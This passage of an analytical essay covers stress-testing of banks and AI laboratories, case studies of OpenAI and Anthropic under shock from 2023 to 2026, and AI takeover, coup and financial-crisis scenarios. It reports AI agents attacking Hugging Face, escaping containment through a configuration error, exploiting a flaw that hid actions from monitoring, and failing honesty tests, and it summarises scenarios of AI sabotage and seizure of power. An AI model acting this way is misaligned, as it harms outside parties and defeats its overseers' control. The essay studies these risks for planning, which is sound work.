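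In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would modify the test. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (Federal Reserve, 2025) invited public comment on the models and on changes planned for 2026. On 4 February 2026 the Federal Reserve approved that year's scenarios but voted to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first (Federal Reserve, 2026). Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said that public feedback would help correct deficiencies in the models. Outsiders may well find errors, but a bank that knows the models in detail can also arrange its business to pass the test without becoming safer, much as SVB adjusted its calculation and left the risk in place.

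### Starting from failure

In a reverse stress test, the testers assume that the firm has failed and work back to what could have caused the failure. This makes it harder to choose a scenario that the firm is certain to survive.

One way SVB could fail was by running out of cash in a day. Examiners thought it could meet withdrawals of $16 billion in one day, according to a summary of the DFPI's review on JD Supra (2023). That was slightly under 10% of its deposits. Its largest depositors held 39% of the total, or about $65 billion, according to an analysis by the federal deposit insurer cited in veridelisi's *Dissecting Depositor Flight*. If they withdrew a quarter of their money on the same day, the bank would run out of cash. The next step is to ask what news would make them do so, and a public announcement of a large loss is an obvious candidate.

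The bank could also fail if losses on its bonds wiped out its $16 billion of equity. Each percentage point rise in interest rates would have reduced the bonds' value by $5.6 billion, so a rise of just under three points would have been enough. A planner who did even this rough calculation would have seen the need to examine rising rates, which the official scenario for 2022 left out.

A reverse test identifies ways a firm could fail, but not how likely they are. Every firm fails in some imaginable scenario, so the planner still has to judge which scenarios are plausible. Managers may also choose far-fetched ones, such as an asteroid strike, because nobody will ask them to prepare for those.

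### Finding the day the money runs out

The same method works for any firm if the planner lists everyone who can withdraw something the firm needs. Depositors and lenders can withdraw money, customers can stop buying, and suppliers can demand payment in advance. For each one, the planner records the most they could take, the shortest notice they must give, and the news that would make them act. If several customers follow one investor's advice, the planner should treat them as a single customer.

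Past runs are a poor guide to how fast the next one will be, because Silicon Valley Bank lost more deposits in one day than Washington Mutual lost in 16. A safer test assumes that people will withdraw their money as fast as their contracts and the payment system allow. AI agents that move money automatically could make runs even faster.

She then compares these withdrawals with the money that the firm can obtain by each date. If C is its cash at the start, R(d) everything it has received by day d, and W(d) everything it has had to pay out by then, the money runs out on the first day when

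W(d) > C + R(d).

R(d) should include borrowed money only from the day it arrives. SVB had plenty of bonds it could have used as security for Federal Reserve loans. But it had not tested borrowing there in 2022, and in the crisis it could not move the bonds quickly enough from the institutions that held them. A planner should ask when the firm last drew on each source of credit, and whether the lender can refuse once bad news is public.

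A hypothetical AI laboratory has $300 million in cash and a bank's promise to lend it another $200 million. On day 0, the press reports that prosecutors are investigating the laboratory.

| Day | What happens ($ million) | Cash if the bank lends | Cash if the bank refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customers reclaim 80 paid in advance | 220 | 220 |
| 3 | Cloud supplier demands a deposit of 150 | 70 | 70 |
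| 5 | Loan of 200 is due to arrive | 270 | 70 |
| 7 | Other suppliers demand 100 in unpaid bills | 170 | −30 |
| 14 | Wages of 60 fall due | 110 | −90 |
| 20 | Computing bill of 140 falls due | −30 | −230 |

The laboratory runs out of money on day 20 if the bank lends and on day 7 if it refuses. Investors have promised $250 million on day 30, which would cover the shortfall in either case but would arrive too late. The cloud supplier's contract is the one to change. If the supplier had to give 30 days' notice before demanding its deposit, the laboratory would last until day 20 even without the loan. With the loan, it would last until the investors' money arrived.

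The planner should repeat the calculation with larger and smaller withdrawals, and can use the results in the numerical fragility test as well. For a firm like Andersen, she can count clients and qualified partners instead of dollars, and find the day on which too few remain for the firm to do its work.

An organisation may stop doing the work that a plan relies on before it runs out of money. If a laboratory's managers cancel the safety team's computing time on day 3 to save cash, the laboratory has failed for the planner's purposes, even if a loan arrives on day 5 and the company survives. The planner should therefore ask which bills managers would stop paying first, and whether safety testing has money that they cannot spend on anything else.

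## AI laboratories under shock, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have come through several shocks since 2023. In November 2023 OpenAI lost its chief executive and took him back within five days. Six months later it dissolved the team it had created to control future AI systems. In February 2026 Anthropic faced a government ban, and in the same week it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Later that year OpenAI halted some of its work after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Both firms were still in business at the beginning of December 2026, so a planner can learn more from these cases about what a laboratory loses in surviving a shock than about what would destroy it.

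### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, so they did not need investors' consent. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo came from outside the company, and the fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was its chief scientist. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day after they removed him as chairman.

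Microsoft, which had reportedly committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the directors to reverse it. Late on Sunday the directors instead appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive, and within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. On Monday OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. More than 700 of about 770 signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned under a deal reached by 22 November. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board.

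OpenAI held as a company, since ChatGPT stayed online and almost nobody left, but the board lost control of it. The directors used their legal power to replace the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the decision last a week. Altman made concessions too. He and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and he accepted an outside investigation. He regained his board seat in March 2024.

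The way OpenAI paid its staff helps explain the result. Much of their pay came as a stake in the company's future profits, which they could sell only when the company arranged a buyer. That autumn, investors were preparing to buy some of these stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. A collapse would have ended the sale. A fall in share value usually weakens a company's hold on its staff, but OpenAI's staff could still rescue the value of their stakes by getting the decision reversed, so their pay gave them a reason to fight the board.

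They could also go to Microsoft, which, according to the letter, had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. One of its executives said publicly that it would match their pay. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to much of its technology, so the group could have resumed work fairly quickly. Nobody knows how many would have moved. In March 2024 Microsoft did hire the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a laboratory of about 70 people, which then stopped competing to build leading models. Moving ten times as many people would have been harder, but Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff was clearly serious.

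The 700 signatures overstate how many employees were loyal to Altman. Employees gave up much less by signing than they would have by resigning, and signing became safer with each name added, as threshold models of crowds would predict. People who signed late knew that most of their colleagues had already signed and might notice who had not. Some signers probably wanted Altman back, while others wanted their money or an end to the crisis, but the directors had to give way whatever the signers' motives.

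The directors gave the staff almost no reasons to weigh against these pressures. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said they had dismissed Altman because he had withheld information from the board for years and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. They had acted in secret because they expected him to undermine them if he found out. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written the directors a memorandum of about 50 pages on Altman's conduct, much of it based on material from another senior executive. Publishing the evidence might have exposed the people who supplied it. Although secrecy may therefore have been necessary before the dismissal, it badly damaged the board's position afterwards.

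In their letter, OpenAI's staff accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee the company and of telling its leaders that allowing it to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, objected to the surprise and said that OpenAI's governance had to change. WilmerHale, the law firm hired to investigate for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or finances, and criticised the directors for acting hastily and without a full inquiry. The new board published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

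Both accounts agree that the directors did not foresee the reaction. WilmerHale found that they had not expected to destabilise the company, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. An assessor could have made a better forecast from public facts. The press had reported the planned share sale in October, and Microsoft's position was well known. Three directors had left during 2023 without being replaced, so only a few people would be making a decision that needed wide support. In 2020 and 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers had left together to found Anthropic. An assessor could not have predicted the letter from these facts, but could have justified a low estimate of the chance that a board could dismiss a popular chief executive against the wishes of his staff and main investor. By contrast, Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, lost his job as chief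 executive in 2017 after major investors demanded that he go, and he did not return.

### The team that ended inside a surviving firm

In July 2023 OpenAI had announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike, another senior researcher, led it. The company gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that July.

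Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and within days OpenAI dissolved the ten-month-old team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never supplied the promised share. OpenAI said that spreading the researchers across the company would help it meet its safety goals, and it put John Schulman, a co-founder, in charge of alignment research. Schulman left for Anthropic that August. Some of the work continued, but OpenAI had lost the team dedicated to it and that team's budget.

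Nobody can prove that the boardroom crisis caused this, but it did remove Sutskever from the board and deprived the team of its strongest protector inside the company. A planner who assessed the team 60 days after the crisis, in January 2024, would have recorded that it held, because it still existed. Some safeguards fail only after the people who defended them have lost an argument and left, so a planner should check again after six months and after a year.

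The best early sign was how much computing power the team received. The company had promised it a specific share, and anyone with access to the company's records could have compared that promise with the hours the team received each month. Another visible sign was that several people who worked on safety left in the first months of 2024. Outsiders heard little from them, partly because OpenAI's exit agreements said departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. Vox revealed those terms the day the team's end became public, and OpenAI then dropped them. A planner should therefore read the exit agreement before taking former staff's silence as reassurance.

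### A government ban on Anthropic

Anthropic's shock came from a customer, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and that autumn it demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve without restrictions. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, publicly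 refused on 26 February.

At 3.47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Some agencies cut off access that day and others within a week. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

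The $200 million agreement was a small part of what Anthropic could lose. Over two years, it was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that the company had announced in February. The order to other companies was far more dangerous, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military and rent computing power to Anthropic. If they had obeyed Hegseth's announcement literally, Anthropic would have lost the machines that run Claude.

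Anthropic's finance chief estimated under oath that the full restrictions would cut revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". He was testifying for a company that needed to show harm, but the government did not rebut the figure. Meanwhile, the business grew very fast, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July. If "multiple billions" meant $5 billion, the loss would have been about 36% of annualised revenue in February but only 8% in July.

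The estimate was for a ban in full force, but on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued an injunction suspending the measures challenged in her court. This growth therefore does not show that the estimate was exaggerated. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had no authority to order a boycott by all military contractors. The government argued that the company's rising valuation and uncancelled contracts showed that it had suffered no lasting harm. The court answered that these reflected the injunction, and that nothing in the record suggested the company would escape the harm without it.

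Part of the ban stayed in force throughout. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and a challenge to the second designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the court refused to suspend that designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, as Mondaq (2026) explains, whereas the first refers to an "adversary". The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit military operations even if the company meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

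The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought the government was retaliating for speech, while the appeals court thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. The appeals court's reading should worry other laboratories more, because it suggests that any firm that restricts what the military may do with its models could face the same designation, even if it negotiates quietly.

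The restriction that remained in force was much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. Contractors may not use Anthropic's products on Pentagon contracts that include the order, but Mondaq notes that they may still be able to use them in the rest of their business. Amazon can therefore keep renting computers to Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) calls such requests long shots in general but gives this one a better chance than most. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major rulings for the executive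 since 2018.

At the start of December 2026, Anthropic was barred from Pentagon contract work but free to trade elsewhere. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on 19 November, the largest sum any company has raised this way. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said on television the next day that Anthropic's products were "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Investors bought the shares while the ban was narrow, so their confidence is not evidence of how the company would fare under a broad ban.

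Anthropic's survival of the narrow ban is only weak evidence that it would survive the full one. Suppose that a robust laboratory would have a 99% chance of surviving the narrow ban and an 80% chance of surviving the full ban, while a fragile one would have chances of 95% and 20%. A planner who initially thought the two types equally likely would raise her probability that Anthropic is robust from 50% to about 51%, and her probability that it would survive the full ban from 50% to about 50.6%. The true figures are unknown, but the result will be similar whenever almost any laboratory would have survived the actual shock.

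The government's dependence on Claude also softened the blow. Hegseth's six-month deadline ran out at the end of August, but staff were still using Claude for research and intelligence weeks later, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which relays BBC reporting. Claude was part of Maven, the military's main system for sorting intelligence, and a former defence official told the BBC that such tools are hard to remove once an organisation has built them in. The department eventually announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). A plan that relies on a ministry to cut off a dangerous model quickly should allow for such a delay, since the Pentagon was late even with a public order, a deadline and a strong wish to comply.

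Anthropic kept its two restrictions even though it lost money and official favour by doing so, which is good evidence that its management will sometimes make such sacrifices for a safeguard. But the restrictions were only written terms. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. The Pentagon has also signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic passed this test if a plan depends only on the company refusing, but if the plan depends on the military not using AI for mass surveillance, the refusal may have changed only which company supplies the model.

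An assessor could have seen the clash coming. On 9 January Hegseth had ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, and newspapers covered the dispute for weeks before the deadline. The form of the punishment was harder to foresee, because officials had treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier and given it a high security clearance. An assessor could still have asked which of the company's suppliers also depended on the government, and how many days the company could operate without them. The ban came three days after the threat, and the company needed another 27 days to obtain an injunction.

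### A promise that lasted until it became expensive

Anthropic also changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in the week of the Pentagon's ultimatum. The policy, first published in September 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards, and the company promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

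Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that it could not meet some of the strictest safeguards alone, and that governments had not produced the common rules it had hoped for in 2023. There is a serious case for this view, because if the most careful laboratory stops and the others do not, less careful firms will build the most capable models. A promise that the company expected to break would also have misled anyone who relied on it.

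Critics argue that a pledge to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic withdrew its pledge as that moment approached. In a close race no laboratory has a significant lead, so the new condition might never apply. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is and how serious the risk is. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Time that he understood the decision but saw it as a sign that methods for controlling risk were falling behind the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

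Both readings lead a planner to the same estimate. Anthropic could change the policy by itself, so the pledge was never much stronger than its managers' current wish to keep it, plus the embarrassment of dropping it. Anyone who read the policy in 2023 could have seen this. There was also a precedent in April 2025, when OpenAI reserved the right to relax its own requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The pledge had never forced a publicly known pause, so the 29 months Anthropic kept it, like calm years in an institution's record, were weak evidence that it would hold under pressure. OpenAI's commitment to Delaware's attorney general about its safety committee differs in that an official outside the company can object if the company abandons it.

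Competition weakened this promise slowly rather than in a sudden shock, but the case shows that a safeguard may already be gone when a shock arrives. In the same week that Anthropic's managers gave up the commitment to pause, they risked billions of dollars to defend narrow restrictions that applied to a single customer. A pause would have stopped the company's main work indefinitely while its rivals continued. This suggests that planners should assess each commitment separately, based on what the organisation would lose by keeping it, and should not rely on a general impression of how principled the organisation is.

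### OpenAI stops some of its own work

OpenAI has shown that it can stop training over security concerns. In August 2026, about five weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced that it had halted training of its most advanced models for two weeks because of security risks in its next model, Astra (Miranda, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, 2026). In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

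The second pause lasted at most 29 days if the incident happened on 2 September, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports, or at most 11 days if it happened on 20 September, as earlier press reports said. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own test environments, and it says it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found.

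At the end of September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what work it had done. In mid-November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, days before Anthropic's shares began trading (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)).

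These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition prevents a laboratory from stopping. OpenAI gave up weeks of training while Anthropic was close behind or ahead, and its engineers carried out the order. Before the summer of 2026, a planner would have had to guess whether engineers could carry out such an order.

But managers chose every one of these halts and had commercial reasons to. A model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and another attack on an outside company would have brought lawsuits and tighter regulation. The company kept selling its existing models during the pauses, so it lost development time but little immediate revenue. The staff sided with Altman against the board in 2023, so they would probably obey a halt he ordered, but nothing in 2026 tested whether they would obey one he opposed.

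Whatever OpenAI improved during its first halt, in August, did not prevent a second containment failure in September. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

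A planner who relies on OpenAI to halt in a future crisis could ask for the records of these pauses to learn who gave the order, how many hours passed before the last training run stopped, which projects were exempt, and whether anyone outside the company confirmed that the machines were idle. A six-month pause that began over the chief executive's objection would be much stronger evidence than either of these pauses, but no leading laboratory has publicly done that.

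### Surviving firms and lost safeguards

| Case | Speed | What held | What gave way | Visible beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Five days | The firm, its staff and its products | The board's power to replace the chief executive | Planned share sale, Microsoft as an alternative employer |
| Superalignment team, 2024 | About six months after the board crisis | The firm and some of the research | The team and its promised computing power | Refused requests, early departures |
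| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Three days from threat to ban, 27 more to an injunction | The firm and its two restrictions | Its Pentagon business | Months of dispute, suppliers that also served the military |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2026 | 29 months | The firm and its risk reports | The pledge | The company could change the policy alone |
| OpenAI's halts, 2026 | Weeks | The firm and its ability to stop training | Containment of its agents | Suspicious activity from May |

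The firm survived in all five cases, but the safeguard at stake survived in only two, Anthropic's restrictions and OpenAI's ability to halt. Laplace's rule would put the chance of losing the firm in the next such case at one in seven, and the chance of losing the safeguard at four in seven. Neither estimate is very reliable. Three of the cases come from one company, the cases became famous because something went wrong, and the table leaves out laboratories such as Inflection that did not last. The gap between the estimates is still large enough to show that a planner should not assume a laboratory's safeguards will survive because the laboratory does.

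One reason for the gap is that many powerful people lose money if a leading laboratory fails, while few do when a safety team closes. Investors, employees, customers and cloud suppliers all had reasons to rescue OpenAI in November 2023, and they did so by overturning its board. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude similarly helped Anthropic survive, but it did not protect Anthropic's restrictions, which the department wanted to remove.

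The chief executive supported both of the safeguards that held. Amodei refused the Pentagon himself, and OpenAI's managers ordered their own pauses. The 2023 board acted against the chief executive and lost, and the superalignment team depended on managers who, by Fortune's account, refused its requests. This pattern rests on very few cases, and some safety work that managers disliked may have survived without outsiders hearing of it. Until there is better evidence, a planner should assume that a safeguard is much less likely to hold if it has to work against management than if management wants it, even within the same laboratory.

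## How AI scenarios and exercises treat institutions

No laboratory or government has yet faced the largest shocks that AI planners worry about, such as an AI system far more capable than the people overseeing it. Planners therefore also use written scenarios and role-played crises. Each assumes that certain institutions will keep working, which is easy to miss because the story is mostly about the technology.

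### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which an American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027, with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, a few months behind. In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and in October someone leaks their memo to the press. A joint committee of company leaders and government officials must then decide whether to keep using the model. The scenario has two endings, and the committee's vote is 6–4 in both. In the "race" ending it votes to continue, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending it votes to slow down and reassess, and the American leadership keeps control of its AI.

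| Institution | What it goes on doing | Where it fails, and why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | Research and sales, in both endings | Its safety team finds the danger but has no power to order a halt |
| White House | Makes the main decisions | In the race ending, officials almost always accept the AI's advice by 2028 |
| Congress | Issues subpoenas, helps displaced workers | Too slow, divided or deferential to the president to stop the company |
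| Outside evaluators | Find that a model could help amateurs make biological weapons | They get the model a week before its release, which goes ahead |
| Britain's AI institute | Keeps its agreement to see models before deployment | OpenBrain counts only external release as deployment, so Britain learns nothing |
| Oversight Committee | Meets and votes, in both endings | In the race ending, an AI controls the evidence it sees from November 2027 |
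| Chinese Communist Party | Governs until 2030, in both endings | In the slowdown ending, its own AI sabotages its response to protests |

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues dismiss Congress and the courts in a single note. They may be right, but they give very little argument for what amounts to a high probability that both branches of government would fail under the scenario's conditions. They give more thought to the staff of OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, whose protests stop the White House from replacing its chief executive, much as OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision to fire Sam Altman in 2023.

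In the race ending, people probably have their last chance to regain control in December 2027, but the AI does not attack until mid-2030. For about two and a half years, presidents and managers still give orders, and older AI models still nominally monitor the new ones. An observer during that time would have concluded that the American government had survived.

The committee works better in the slowdown ending, partly because of the safeguards its members set up. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's rules, and every member can read the others' conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly get its help in a plot. Both main parties get equal access to the AI before the 2028 election, partly because members fear that someone would expose an unfair arrangement. A planner can check whether a real committee has such safeguards. The vote is less informative, since only two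 members' votes separate the two endings.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, accepts that such a detailed story is unlikely to come true as written. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are valuable for working through what might happen. If a story depends on 15 independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them happen is about 21%. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the scenario's dates as roughly the most likely ones, and put their median date for human-level AI somewhat later.

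At least one of AI 2027's assumptions about government already looks doubtful. In the scenario, the White House first makes plans to use the Defense Production Act in August 2027, to take computers from OpenBrain's competitors. The real government threatened to use that law against Anthropic in February 2026, 18 months earlier, to remove the company's restrictions on military use. A planner who took the scenario's timing literally would have prepared too late for this kind of shock.

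### Institutions that keep their form

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control gradually, without a sudden shock or a plot by AI systems. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but perhaps more because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. If AI does most of the work, it will also produce most of the tax revenue, and governments will have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them.

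Their closest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and it depends less on everyone else. The comparison only partly supports the argument, because Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, which suggests that institutions built before the money arrived can survive it.

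In the milder version of this future, elections continue and public services may even improve. But politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Oversight boards still meet, although their members need more AI to understand the decisions they review. A planner would record a success if she had defined the state's function as paying pensions on time, but might record a failure if she had defined it as changing a policy after voters reject it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make and how much money these systems spend without supervision, which could reveal the change before an election does.

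*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment might cause unrest or reduce the spending that pays for data centres, and progress could then stall while the state still needed its people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version of gradual loss of control in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. A planner who expects that version can look for vulnerabilities in the usual way, but in Kulveit and colleagues' version there may never be such an event.

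### Coups without supporters

Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines what happens if AI can do their jobs. It lists three dangers. First, military and government leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Second, the heads of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to them and sell those systems to the state. Third, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that can plan a coup or develop weapons for one.

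Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%. These figures are only illustrative, because real commanders watch one another. But they show how a few people who can refuse may protect a government even when each would probably obey.

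This would weaken the comparison with past cases such as the Soviet coup of 1991, when troops did not carry out the plotters' orders. A planner who expects soldiers or officials to refuse an illegal order should therefore find out which of their jobs the state is automating. Forethought's first danger depends on armies handing over command to AI as well as paperwork, which they may do slowly. Even in AI 2027, military procurement delays the Pentagon's early use of OpenBrain's models.

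### Two opposite effects on a government's stability

AI could stabilise a government by helping it find opponents before they organise and by replacing soldiers who might desert. It could also destabilise the government by adding shocks, such as cyberattacks, sudden unemployment and protests that form too fast for officials to respond.

A planner has to estimate AI's effect on how often shocks happen separately from its effect on whether an institution survives them. Suppose a government faces a severe shock in 5% of years and falls in 40% of those years, which gives a yearly risk of 2%. If AI halves the government's chance of falling in a shock but triples the number of shocks, the yearly risk rises to 3% (15% × 20%).

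The best evidence that AI surveillance has a stabilising effect comes from China. Martin Beraja and colleagues' *AI-tocracy* (2023) found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. Places that had bought more then had fewer protests in weather that usually encourages them. This is fairly good evidence that surveillance reduces ordinary local protests, but it does not show that surveillance would save a government whose army was deserting. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989, but the government still fell because identifying protesters did not make anyone willing to shoot them.

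No state has replaced most of its security forces with AI, so there is no comparable evidence on automated soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI officials would not challenge authority out of personal conviction, as long as the state controls them successfully. If that control fails, automation could make collapse more sudden, because thousands of copies of one system might all stop obeying at the same moment, whereas human soldiers have different thresholds for deserting. The Chinese government falls this way in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, although a story is not evidence of how likely that is.

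The evidence for added shocks is also indirect. In September 2025, young people in Nepal who were angry about corruption and a social media ban began mass protests, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Protesters then used Discord, a chat service for gamers, to debate who should lead an interim government. This shows how fast people can now coordinate, but they used ordinary phones and software. AI might also help the police act faster, as much as it helps protesters.

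Cyberattacks have so far disrupted governments' work more than they have threatened governments' survival. In 2022 criminals disabled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency but stayed in office. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that AI agents can now carry out such operations much faster, but its target was a company. Nobody knows how a government would cope with hundreds of attacks at once.

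### A financial crisis in minutes

Bank runs have already become much faster. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI could shorten what used to take days or weeks to minutes or hours.

Banks and investment firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day they try to survive, and must either run, by selling risky assets and calling in loans, or stay. An institution that runs when there is no crisis sells too cheaply, and one that stays in a crisis may go bankrupt.

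Suppose an institution loses 10 units if it sells and no crisis comes, and 100 if it holds and one does. If p is the chance of a crisis, the expected loss is 10(1 − p) from selling and 100p from holding, so selling is better once p exceeds 10/110, or about 9%. The first sellers get the best prices, so the loss from holding through a crisis grows as others sell. If that loss reaches 200, selling is better once p exceeds about 5%. The sales also make a crisis more likely, which gives the remaining institutions another reason to sell.

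All of this can happen without AI, but AI could make each step faster. It can interpret news and trade faster than people, and learn how competitors' systems behave from their trades. If many institutions buy their data and AI from the same few companies, their systems will probably detect the same danger and sell at the same time. Sales that were once spread over several days could then happen almost at once.

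The same speed can stop a small shock. If the systems calculate that prices have fallen too far, they buy, and the fall ends. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect fewer small disturbances but more extreme crises, which would make a calm record even weaker evidence of safety. They also doubt that AI would assess a severe crisis correctly. A typical developed country has a systemic banking crisis about one year in 43, and each crisis differs in its details, so the systems have very few examples to learn from.

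The historical evidence comes from simpler trading programs, which contributed to the stock market crash of October 1987 and to several "flash crashes" since. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in about half an hour. These cases support the claim about speed, but a fall in share prices that reverses within the hour is much less serious than a banking crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann offer a reasoned argument but no new data or simulation. Some limits on speed would remain, because markets close overnight and a bank can require a person to approve large sales.

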